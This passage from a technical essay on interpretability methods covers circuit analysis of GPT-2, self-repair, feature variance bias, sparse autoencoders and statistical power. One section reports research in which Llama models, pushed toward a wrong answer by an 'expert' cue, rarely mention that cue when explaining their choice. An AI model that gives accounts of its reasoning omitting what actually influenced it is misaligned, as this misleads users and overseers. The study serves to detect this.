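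The task, indirect object identification, is to supply the next name in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's.

### The proposed algorithm

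The candidate algorithm finds all the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues matched these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information between positions. Some heads detect that John has appeared before. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer three "name-mover" heads away from John. The name movers attend to Mary instead and copy her name into the output. Two "negative name movers" lower the copied name's logit, possibly to prevent overconfidence.

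The S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the repeated name: where it first appeared and which name it is. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The average logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ (for position) and $t$ (for the name itself) are 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. Reversing only the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, so on average the model still favoured Mary. An experimenter who scored this signal by IIA would probably record mostly failures, although reversing it removes half of the gap between the names. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, almost as strongly in favour of John.

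### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers they had identified, all at once, to check whether they had missed any. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name to copy. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

After the name movers were knocked out, other heads took over, and Wang and colleagues called eight of these backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. The other four were more varied, and two of them copied both names equally. The knockout also changed the negative name movers. They lowered the right name's score by less, and one began to raise it.

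In an undisturbed run, the name movers directly raise the right name's logit more than any other heads do, though they would hardly seem to matter if judged by the 5% drop.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with spare components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

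They prompted the model for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less.

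### Direct and total effects

So far, a mechanism's contribution has meant the change in the output when later layers are free to react. McGrath and colleagues call this the total effect. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its ordinary value. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect}.$$

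If a head adds 0.5 to a logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with a method they called path patching. It copies in a head's output from another sentence, but only along paths that reach the final output without passing through another attention head, so backup heads can't react. They used this method to identify the name movers before knocking out any heads.

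A component's direct effect leaves out everything it does through later components. The S-inhibition heads work by changing what the name movers attend to, so a ranking by direct effect would place them far too low. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers of their model had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

A head's direct effect can also be larger than the effect of removing it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. One explanation is a backup head that adds nothing in ordinary runs but adds 0.7 when the first head is removed. Another is erasure, in which a later component subtracts 0.7 in response to the first head and stops when that head is removed. The next table shows the calculation for both cases.

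| Change in the logit | Backup | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of removing the first head | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary contribution of the later component | 0 | −0.7 |
| Ordinary contribution of the two together | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Total effect of removing the first head | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total effect of removing both | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Removing a head understates what it ordinarily does if a backup takes over, but if a later component normally erases part of the head's contribution, the removal correctly measures what is left. The head's direct and total effects are identical in the two cases, but removing both components distinguishes them. Real networks contain both kinds of compensation. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, almost all of the response at layer 23 of 32 came from MLPs that erased less, so the total effect may be the fairer measure there.

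### How much of the loss comes back

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in several models and measured the effect on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. For many heads in late layers, the components after them made up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model's prediction improved when the head was removed. Multiplying every measured effect by a fixed number therefore can't correct for self-repair.

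Some of this repair involves no substitute at all. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the hidden vector by a factor $S$ proportional to the vector's length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the network divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything that remains grows slightly. If nothing else reacts, the change in a logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\times\text{direct effect}.$$

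Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect of the removal is −0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for around 30% on average, but they treat the figure as rough and give it sometimes as a share of the self-repair and sometimes as a share of the direct effect. They suggest holding the factor fixed during the experiment. Measuring a logit difference should also help, because the rescaling then affects only the gap between two answers' logits, and a 2% change adds only 0.07 to a gap of 3.56.

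Rushing and Nanda also think self-repair isn't too worrying, because a few components matter far more than the rest, and a measurement that understates all of them will usually still find the important ones. This is a good defence of searches for the main parts of a mechanism. It doesn't help much with minor contributors, and they accept that self-repair could cause researchers to include or leave out borderline components by mistake.

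### Removing components together

Wang and colleagues built joint removal into their test of whether an explanation is complete. Their example is a model with two identical circuits (sets of components and connections that carry out a behaviour), either of which is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that includes only one circuit reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, but removing that circuit from the model exposes the omission, because the model still works.

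In general, let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the proposed circuit and $K$ any set of components in $C$. The circuit is complete if

$$\big|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

is small for every choice of $K$, where the backslash means "without". A simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which fell short by 0.46. Without joint removals, the simpler one would have looked better. After Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads, the model kept working much better than the simpler circuit did.

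The 26-head circuit passed that test but not the hardest one. The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets to remove, too many to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. Some sets built this way gave a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

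Automated searches have the same problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using a search that removes the connections with the least measured effect. Circuits from the same model often contained different connections but performed the same computation. They suggest that many connections can be removed individually with little effect because others can carry the same information, so small differences in the input determine which ones the search keeps. A connection's absence from one such circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

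### Concentrating the behaviour by further training

One option is to train away the spare routes that make a mechanism hard to measure. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this for four behaviours in eight models, including name completion in GPT-2 Small. Each round ranks the connections between components by their estimated effect and cuts the weakest, up to 30% of them. A cut connection carries its value from a different prompt, so it no longer provides information about the right answer. The method then trains a small set of added weights until the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output probabilities. If accuracy or general language ability falls too far, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

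For name completion, this method reduced GPT-2 Small from 2,041 connections to a median of 58 over three runs. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, and 17 of them were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It included all three name movers but left out three of the eight backups. Those three may have ranked low because backups do little until another component fails.

Senthil Kumar then ran interchange interventions on two variables of the algorithm. The intermediate variable is the name to suppress, and it is assigned to the S-inhibition heads that feed the name movers. The output variable is the name to produce, and it is assigned to the name movers. The control was a circuit with the original weights that was just large enough to match the condensed circuit's accuracy. Each score comes from 200 prompt pairs in each of three runs.

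| Network | Connections | IIA, name to suppress | IIA, name to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Small | 2,041 | 0.645 | 0.995 |
| Control, original weights | 256 | 0.735 | 0.985 |
| Condensed circuit | 58 | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Swapping unrelated heads for the intermediate variable gave scores of at most 0.04, so the higher scores in this task, unlike the carry scores, could not come from inert features. Even a score of 0.645 is good evidence that the S-inhibition heads affect the answer.

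The output scores are high even in the unmodified model, where backups can replace the name movers. The swap seems to change only what the final step receives from the name movers, so later heads still receive the original outputs and have no loss to compensate for. Unlike a knockout, which only removes a name, a swap also supplies a rival one. Routes that bypass the name movers matter more for the name to suppress. If the swap reaches only the name movers, backup heads still receive the original signal and can keep supporting the original answer. This would help explain why Wang and colleagues got such a large reversal, from 3.55 to −3.16, when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' entire outputs.

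### What condensation adds to the evidence

The control keeps the original weights, so closing most of the other connections was enough alone to raise the intermediate score from 0.645 to 0.735. This suggests that those connections had been counteracting the swap. Senthil Kumar also cut the control down to the size of the condensed circuit. In two of the three runs it could no longer do the task. In the third it still got 88.5% of the answers right, and its IIA was 0.845, compared with 0.965 for the condensed circuit. The 0.965 figure is above the range of 0.910 to 0.945 given for the condensed circuit in the main test, so the two tests may have differed in some way. With the weights unchanged, the score rose as the circuit got smaller, though the last increase is based on a single run.

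This fits the idea that spreading a mechanism over many routes lowers its IIA, even if the mechanism is real. The rest of the gain, from the control to the condensed circuit, is harder to attribute. Training could have removed competing routes or strengthened the S-inhibition signal. A swap in the retrained model with all its connections open would help separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

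Other measurements point to less redundancy. In the condensed name-completion circuits, a median of 15% of connections lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points when removed alone, compared with none in the matched circuits with original weights. Senthil Kumar also removed pairs of connections across all four behaviours. For 87% of the strong pair effects, removing both connections did less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If the connections backed each other up, removing either one would do little damage and removing both would do a lot. There is no matching figure for the original models, so condensation may not be the cause of this pattern.

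The condensed model's score of 0.930 can't be assumed to hold for GPT-2 Small, which is a different model. On name completion, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model about 96% of the time. Across all behaviours and models, most of the retained connections already ranked near the top in the original model. But training matched only the outputs, so the same connections could now carry different information. The extra training also made the models a median of 9% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Senthil Kumar ran the interchange test on only one behaviour in one model, so the link between spread and score still needs testing elsewhere.

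## Features that matter equally but occupy unequal shares of the hidden vector

In the name-completion task, backup heads made important components look unimportant. A mechanism with no backup can also go unnoticed if it accounts for little of the variation in the hidden vector. Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders choose features largely by how much variation they capture, so they can discard such a mechanism before anyone runs a swap.

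In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several properties of the input, each for its own output. The properties mattered equally for the task but took up very different shares of the hidden vector.

### An easy property and a hard one

The simplest of these networks is a four-layer MLP with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. One output should equal the input $A$. The other should be 1 if an odd number of the inputs $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are 1:

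$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W+X+Y+Z) \bmod 2.$$

The other 27 inputs are noise. After training, the network made no errors on new inputs for either property. The hard property takes more processing in the early layers, but the network has computed both by the last hidden layer, and a single linear step turns each into an answer.

To measure each property's share of that layer, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the hidden vector $h$ from the property's value $f$. With averages subtracted from both, the share of variance explained is

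$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bf - h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2},$$

where $B$ holds the regression coefficients. The second form applies to a yes-or-no property that is true for a share $p$ of inputs, and $\delta$ is the difference between the average hidden vectors when it is true and when it is false.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiment, reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. Each property is true half the time, so a tenfold difference in variance means the easy property moves the hidden vector about three times as far.

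Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. Shifting the hidden vector by a multiple of the easy property's $\delta$ could reverse every answer about the easy property without changing any about the hard one. The hard property's $\delta$ worked the same way, except that very large shifts also disturbed the easy answers. Smaller shifts were enough to reverse the hard answers because the final layer responds more strongly per unit of distance in that direction.

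The hard property therefore contributes heavily to its own output, unlike the weak feature B in the two-feature network, and swapping the right feature should give a high IIA. Measuring logits instead of answers revealed B's effect, but it can't reveal the effect of a feature that the featurizer has already discarded.

### What changes the gap

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy property almost at once, and a linear classifier could read it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The easy property's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard property. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

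The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard property. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, and each leaves different intermediate results in the hidden vector. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, which captures anything the network computes from those four inputs alone. The gap was still large when the network learned both properties together. When it learned the hard property first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard property had a slight lead. In the 2025 paper, the researchers accept that the word "bias" is open to dispute, since the two properties require different computations, but they point out that variance-based analyses will still give a lopsided picture.

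Lampinen and colleagues also found that rare properties, true in 10% of inputs, explained less variance than equally difficult ones that were true in 50%. They suggest that a network learns rare properties later because fewer training examples contain them. The formula above provides another reason for the difference in variance, because $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A rare property would explain only 36% as much variance as a common one even if it moved the hidden vector just as far.

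In transformers that produced a series of labels, properties that the model had to report earlier usually explained more variance just before the logits, though their position in the output made little difference in the part of the model that reads the input. The number of possible values also had an effect. A noun's identity explained much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural.

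These patterns have exceptions, so no simple correction will restore the missing features. Colour, the easiest property to learn, accounted for more of the variance in some image classifiers, but shape accounted for more in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, on the same task. In the small MLPs, the hard property accounted for slightly more variance by the end of training under one common combination of settings, the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout.

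### How variance decides which features survive

A made-up hidden layer with similar proportions shows what happens to the hard property under each method. It has four perpendicular directions. The final layer multiplies the value along the easy direction by 1 to get the first output's logit, multiplies the value along the hard direction by 3.16 to get the second's, and ignores the other two directions.

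| Direction | Variance | Share of variance | Change in the logit when the property switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy property | 10 | 50% | 6.32 |
| First unused direction | 4.5 | 22.5% | 0 |
| Second unused direction | 4.5 | 22.5% | 0 |
| Hard property | 1 | 5% | 6.32 |

The easy property takes the values ±3.16 and the hard one ±1, and both have the same effect on their logits. Principal component analysis still ranks the hard property last. Keeping three components would retain 95% of the variance but lose the hard property completely.

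The trained network behaved similarly. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only its top two principal components, it still identified the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy properties moved the hard one to lower-ranked components. Dropping the lowest-ranked components loses information, but keeping every component and using swaps to choose among them does not, because the full set is a rotation of the hidden vector.

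Similarity comparisons have a related weakness. Representational similarity analysis, which is common in neuroscience, measures the distances between a network's hidden vectors for many pairs of inputs and checks whether a second network has the same pattern of distances. In the made-up layer, a difference in the easy property adds 40 to the squared distance between two inputs, and a difference in the hard property adds only 4, so the pattern depends mostly on the easy property. In some of Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons, networks that computed the same hard properties looked less similar to one another than to networks that computed only easy ones.

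For sparse autoencoders, the bias comes from the training loss. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, give the standard form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector, each $z_i \ge 0$ is the value of a feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Take a property that moves the hidden vector a distance $s$ along its own direction when it is true, and give it one feature with value $z$. Its part of the loss on those inputs is $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. If $s$ is no more than $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero and the feature disappears. Otherwise, including the feature lowers the average loss by

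$$p\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

In the hypothetical layer, $s$ is 6.32 for the easy property and 2 for the hard one. With $\lambda = 2$, the easy feature lowers the loss by 14.2 and the hard feature by 0.5. With $\lambda = 4$, the easy feature lowers it by 9.3, but the hard feature is no longer worth including. This calculation doesn't use the final layer's weights, so it doesn't account for the hard property's effect on the output.

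Sparse autoencoders also miss rare concepts because of the factor $p$. Muhamed and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may take an autoencoder with a billion features. They instead trained autoencoders further on text from the relevant subject, and also tried a loss that gives more weight to the worst-reconstructed examples. Both changes can help with a rare concept. The reweighted loss is unlikely to help with a common property that has a small $s$, because leaving that property out never causes a large error.

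A good reconstruction score does little to rule out such losses. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An autoencoder could explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. They removed the direction before training and added it back to the rebuilt vector afterwards. At the same sparsity, the new autoencoders did up to 44% less damage to the model when the rebuilt vector replaced the original.

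Keeping only the features that reappear when one retrains an autoencoder may introduce the same bias. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that, in two vision models, the features whose effects carried over to every other training run usually captured more variance than random feature sets of the same size.

### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

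DAS largely avoids this problem because it trains on the output. In the made-up layer, swapping the hard direction reverses the second answer, so DAS could find that direction despite its small variance. But DAS requires a candidate algorithm that already includes the hard property as a variable, so a researcher who doesn't yet know what the network computes needs another way to find features.

One option is to change what a sparse autoencoder has to preserve. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders to keep the model's output probabilities the same when the rebuilt vector replaces the original. These autoencoders explained more of the model's performance with fewer features. Under this objective, leaving out the easy property in the made-up layer would do as much damage as leaving out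 the hard one.

This doesn't prevent training from neglecting mechanisms with small effects. The KL divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two answers are equally likely, shifting their logit difference by 1 gives a divergence of 0.12, while shifting it by 0.1 gives 0.00125. A mechanism with a tenth of the effect on the logits therefore has about a hundredth of the influence on training.

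Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, take a different approach, which they call CODEC. They first calculate how much each hidden unit contributes to a single output number $y$, usually the highest logit, and then look for patterns in the contributions. The calculation uses integrated gradients. It changes the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (such as a blank image) to the actual input $x$, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 along the way. The contribution of unit $j$ is

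$$c_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_j c_j = y(x) - y(x').$$

The first factor in the integral is how strongly the output responds to the unit, and the second is how quickly the unit changes. The contributions of all the units in the layer add up to the total change in the output. Melander and colleagues approximate the integral in ten steps.

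Suppose each direction in the made-up layer is a separate unit, $y$ is the sum of the two logits, and the baseline is zero. The easy unit contributes 1 × ±3.16 and the hard unit contributes 3.16 × ±1, so their contributions vary equally. The unused units contribute nothing.

CODEC works less well if the two properties share neurons. If two neurons hold the sum and the difference of the properties, as in the 45-degree example at the start, each neuron's contribution mixes both. The easy property then accounts for ten times as much of the variation in contributions as the hard one, as it does for activations. CODEC can therefore remove the bias when properties have their own neurons, but may need a featurizer first when they share neurons.

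### Results and limits of CODEC

CODEC computes a list of contributions $c$ for each input, then trains a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each list as $Dz$ by minimising $\lVert c - Dz\rVert^2$. Each column of $D$ is a mode, a group of units that tend to contribute together, and $z$ holds the weight of each mode for that input.

Melander and colleagues tested the method mainly on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images. The autoencoders explained 85% of the variance in contributions, averaged over layers, and 84% of the variance in activations. At every layer, the contributions were concentrated in fewer units than the activations were. A channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern across the image. Removing the 2% of channels that stood out in the two modes most relevant to the "black widow" class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on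 others. Across classes, the contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes found from activations.

A second image classifier, ViT-B, gave clearer evidence that a feature can represent a class without helping the network identify it. In its main hidden vectors, activation modes correlated more closely with image classes than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in an activation mode hurt performance on other classes more than on the mode's own class. Removing contribution modes did more damage to the intended class, although the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to models of the retina, where it found groups of model cells that act together to drive the output.

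They report no direct test of whether small contributions survive the decomposition. The form of the loss suggests that many would not, because it squares the errors in $c$, so a contribution one tenth as large counts for about a hundredth as much. The missing 15% of the variance could include many small contributions.

The sparsity step makes this more likely. The autoencoder passes each mode's weight through a function with a maximum of 1, then sets weights below a threshold to zero. With the standard threshold of 0.9, every weight is either zero or between 0.9 and 1, so a mode can't be slightly active. A weak mechanism would need its own mode with small entries. Melander and colleagues found that reconstruction was worse with a threshold of 0.9 than with 0.5, and that an additional sparsity penalty made little difference.

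The analysis of modes also uses only positive contributions. In GPT-2 Small, that would leave out the negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit. Using the highest logit as the target can also miss mechanisms that mainly affect other answers. However, Melander and colleagues also tried the difference between the top two predictions as the target, and could reconstruct those contributions just as well. For language models, they have only measured how long contributions take to compute (about 8 seconds per 128-token input for a model with 5.4 billion parameters) and have not yet decomposed those contributions into modes.

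### Splitting the weights

A third approach leaves the hidden vector alone and divides up the network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads from one direction $v_c$ and writes to one direction $u_c$. A separate network estimates the piece's importance $g_c$ at each token, from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, removing any amount of the piece should leave the model's output unchanged. To enforce this, training multiplies every piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises changes in the output probabilities. It chooses some of these numbers at random and others to change the probabilities as much as possible. This method does not depend directly on how much variance a feature has.

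Training also penalises the total importance of the pieces, so that the model needs as few as possible at each token. Another penalty rises slightly faster than a piece's frequency of use. A piece that is important half of the time therefore receives a larger penalty than two pieces together that are each important a quarter of the time, which favours separating mechanisms that training might otherwise merge. Rare use is therefore not a disadvantage in itself. In a language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces remained in use, with an average of 205 at each token. But Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million, so they would not count a piece that is fully important at fewer than one token in a million and unimportant elsewhere.

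The estimates mostly sort pieces into important and unimportant, so they work less well for weakly used pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how the model's prediction loss changes when they keep only pieces above a certain importance. The last column gives the percentage of the original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces kept at each token | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
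|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing only the pieces whose estimated importance was zero raised the loss by 0.22. Some of them may matter more than estimated, or many tiny effects may add up. The choice of pieces to remove also makes a large difference. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160.

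Bushnaq and colleagues think complete resistance to such attacks is too strict a requirement. A network may contain many inactive circuits whose small interference effects normally cancel out. For example, if 10,000 circuits each raise or lower a logit by 0.001 at random, their total effect is typically about 0.1. Removing only the ones that lower it would leave an effect of about 5. They accept that inactive circuits are slightly involved in computing the output, but consider a much shorter description worth the small loss of accuracy.

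They also suggest replacing near-binary importance with a continuous scale. A researcher could then start with the pieces that affect the output most and add weaker ones until the description recovers the model's full performance.

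## Very small effects and how many trials they need

A researcher who keeps adding weaker pieces to a description, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, will eventually reach effects that are hard to tell from zero. For example, *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a study of how language models explain their own answers, reports an effect of +0.00047 in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. On the scale used, 1 is the effect of changing the information that influenced the answer.

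### A cue and the explanation that follows it

The test uses multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. Each question follows a statement that a domain expert concluded the answer is, say, C. The named option is always wrong. This cue raised Llama-3.2-1B's rate of choosing that option by 29.7 percentage points. When Eftekharizadeh asked the model why it had chosen C, only 1.4% of its explanations mentioned the expert. The model could still use the cue to compose an explanation without mentioning it, so the transcripts don't show whether it did.

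Eftekharizadeh therefore edited the hidden vector in layer 2 at the last token before the answer. Each question also has a second prompt, in which the expert names a different wrong option, say D. From many such pairs, a least-squares fit estimates how the hidden vector changes when the cue changes from C to D, which gives a direction $v$ of length 1. With $h_C$ and $h_D$ for the hidden vectors under the two cues, the edit is

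$$h^{*} = h_C + \big(v\cdot(h_D-h_C)\big)\,v.$$

This is the same swap as in DAS with one direction. However, the fit uses only hidden vectors, not the output, so unlike DAS in the two-feature network, it can't select a direction for its large effect.

The measured output is the set of probabilities for the first token of the explanation. Let $p$ be these probabilities under the original cue, $p'$ under the changed cue, and $p^{*}$ after the edit. The effect is

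$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_w \big(p^{*}(w)-p(w)\big)\,u(w)}{\sum_w \big(p'(w)-p(w)\big)\,u(w)}, \qquad u(w)=\log\frac{p'(w)}{p(w)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the edit moved the probabilities as far as changing the cue in the prompt did. Over 335 questions, the average was +0.000467, with a 95% interval from 0.000198 to 0.000750, so the edit had about 1/2,100 of the effect of changing the cue.

### Comparison with directions that carry no cue

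An interval above zero means that editing along this direction has an effect, but almost any edit might have one, so Eftekharizadeh repeated the experiment with two kinds of null direction. One came from the same fitting procedure with scrambled option labels. The other was a random direction drawn to match the typical spread of the hidden vectors.

The evidence standard, fixed before the test, has three conditions. The interval for the cue's effect must exclude zero. The null direction must reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio. The null's own effect must also lie within 0.10 of zero. Llama-3.2-1B met all three conditions in each of three runs against both nulls, with scrambled directions reproducing 16 to 23% of the effect and random ones 1 to 4%.

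Scrambled labels provide a harder test than random directions. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0028, and in every run this was larger than the effect of erasing a random direction. But erasing a direction derived from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so the result failed the harder test.

An audit of the edits makes the result for Llama-3.2-1B less convincing too. All the directions have length 1, but how far an edit moves the hidden vector depends on how far apart $h_C$ and $h_D$ lie along that direction. The cue edit was about three times as large as the scrambled-label edit and twelve times as large as the random one. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, scrambled-label edits of equal size would have reproduced roughly 42 to 65% of the cue's effect, and the model would probably have failed. This calculation is rough, and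 Eftekharizadeh deliberately left the results unscaled. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a control that measures how much effect any perturbation of the same size at the same place would produce.

Matching the sizes creates its own problem here, because a null edit of the same size would push the hidden vector to a value that neither prompt produces. The cue direction follows the difference between the two prompts, so the hidden vectors naturally differ a lot along it and little along other directions.

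The edit may also carry information other than the option's identity. The model always explains answer C, so changing the cue to D also makes the expert disagree with that answer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the disagreement from the effect of the option's identity.

### Decodable but barely used

The cue was very easy to read from the hidden vectors in both models. On questions left out of the fit, the estimated option effects accounted for 94.1% of the squared difference between $h_C$ and $h_D$ in Llama-3.2-1B and 95.5% in Llama-3.2-3B. Yet the cue's effect on answers was less than half as large in the 1B model, at 29.7 percentage points compared with 63.8 in the 3B model.

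These percentages also help explain the tiny effect. The edit must have carried over at least 94% of the squared difference at that position, yet the explanation hardly changed. The model can probably still use the cue directly at later tokens, because the expert's sentence remains in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh chose layer 2 because the cue was most decodable there. This criterion favours early layers, where hidden vectors still resemble the words of the prompt. The effect of 0.00047 is therefore the contribution of one position in one layer, and the explanation as a whole could depend on the cue much more.

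Other studies have found information that is easy to decode but has little effect. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. Removing sparse-autoencoder features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes emotion information that reaches the final logits but rarely changes the answer. The effects of this information were statistically significant in five conditions but never exceeded 0.0206.

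*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers that count objects, swapping middle-layer tokens changed the answer even though a probe recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, the count could be recovered from the object tokens, but those tokens no longer affected the answer. An experimenter therefore can't use a probe's accuracy to predict how large an effect will be or how many trials to plan.

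### Why halving an effect quadruples the trials

Suppose one trial has an average effect $\delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ independent trials then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects an effect if the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

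$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad n \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The effect appears squared in the denominator, so an effect half as large needs four times as many trials.

For IIA, each trial either agrees with the algorithm or doesn't, so $\sigma$ is about 0.5 when agreement is near 50%. In the two-feature network, the true weak feature scored 55% when the dominant feature was neutral on a tenth of the inputs. Distinguishing that score from 50% takes $7.85\times0.25/0.05^2$, or about 780 pairs. The table gives the number of pairs needed for other scores.

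| True agreement | Pairs needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52.5% | 3,100 |
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 50.1% | 2 million |

These numbers assume that the experimenter knows inert features score exactly 50%. If the experimenter instead estimates that baseline from a control feature tested on separate pairs, the tested feature and the control each need about 1,560 pairs. Reusing a few prompts in many pairs makes the trials less independent, which further raises the number of pairs needed.

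Published experiments are often smaller. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 100 pairs for most settings. An earlier version used 50 and reached the same conclusions, which is reassuring for the large effects the paper studies. But with a yes-or-no score, 100 pairs would reliably detect agreement only if it were about 64% or higher.

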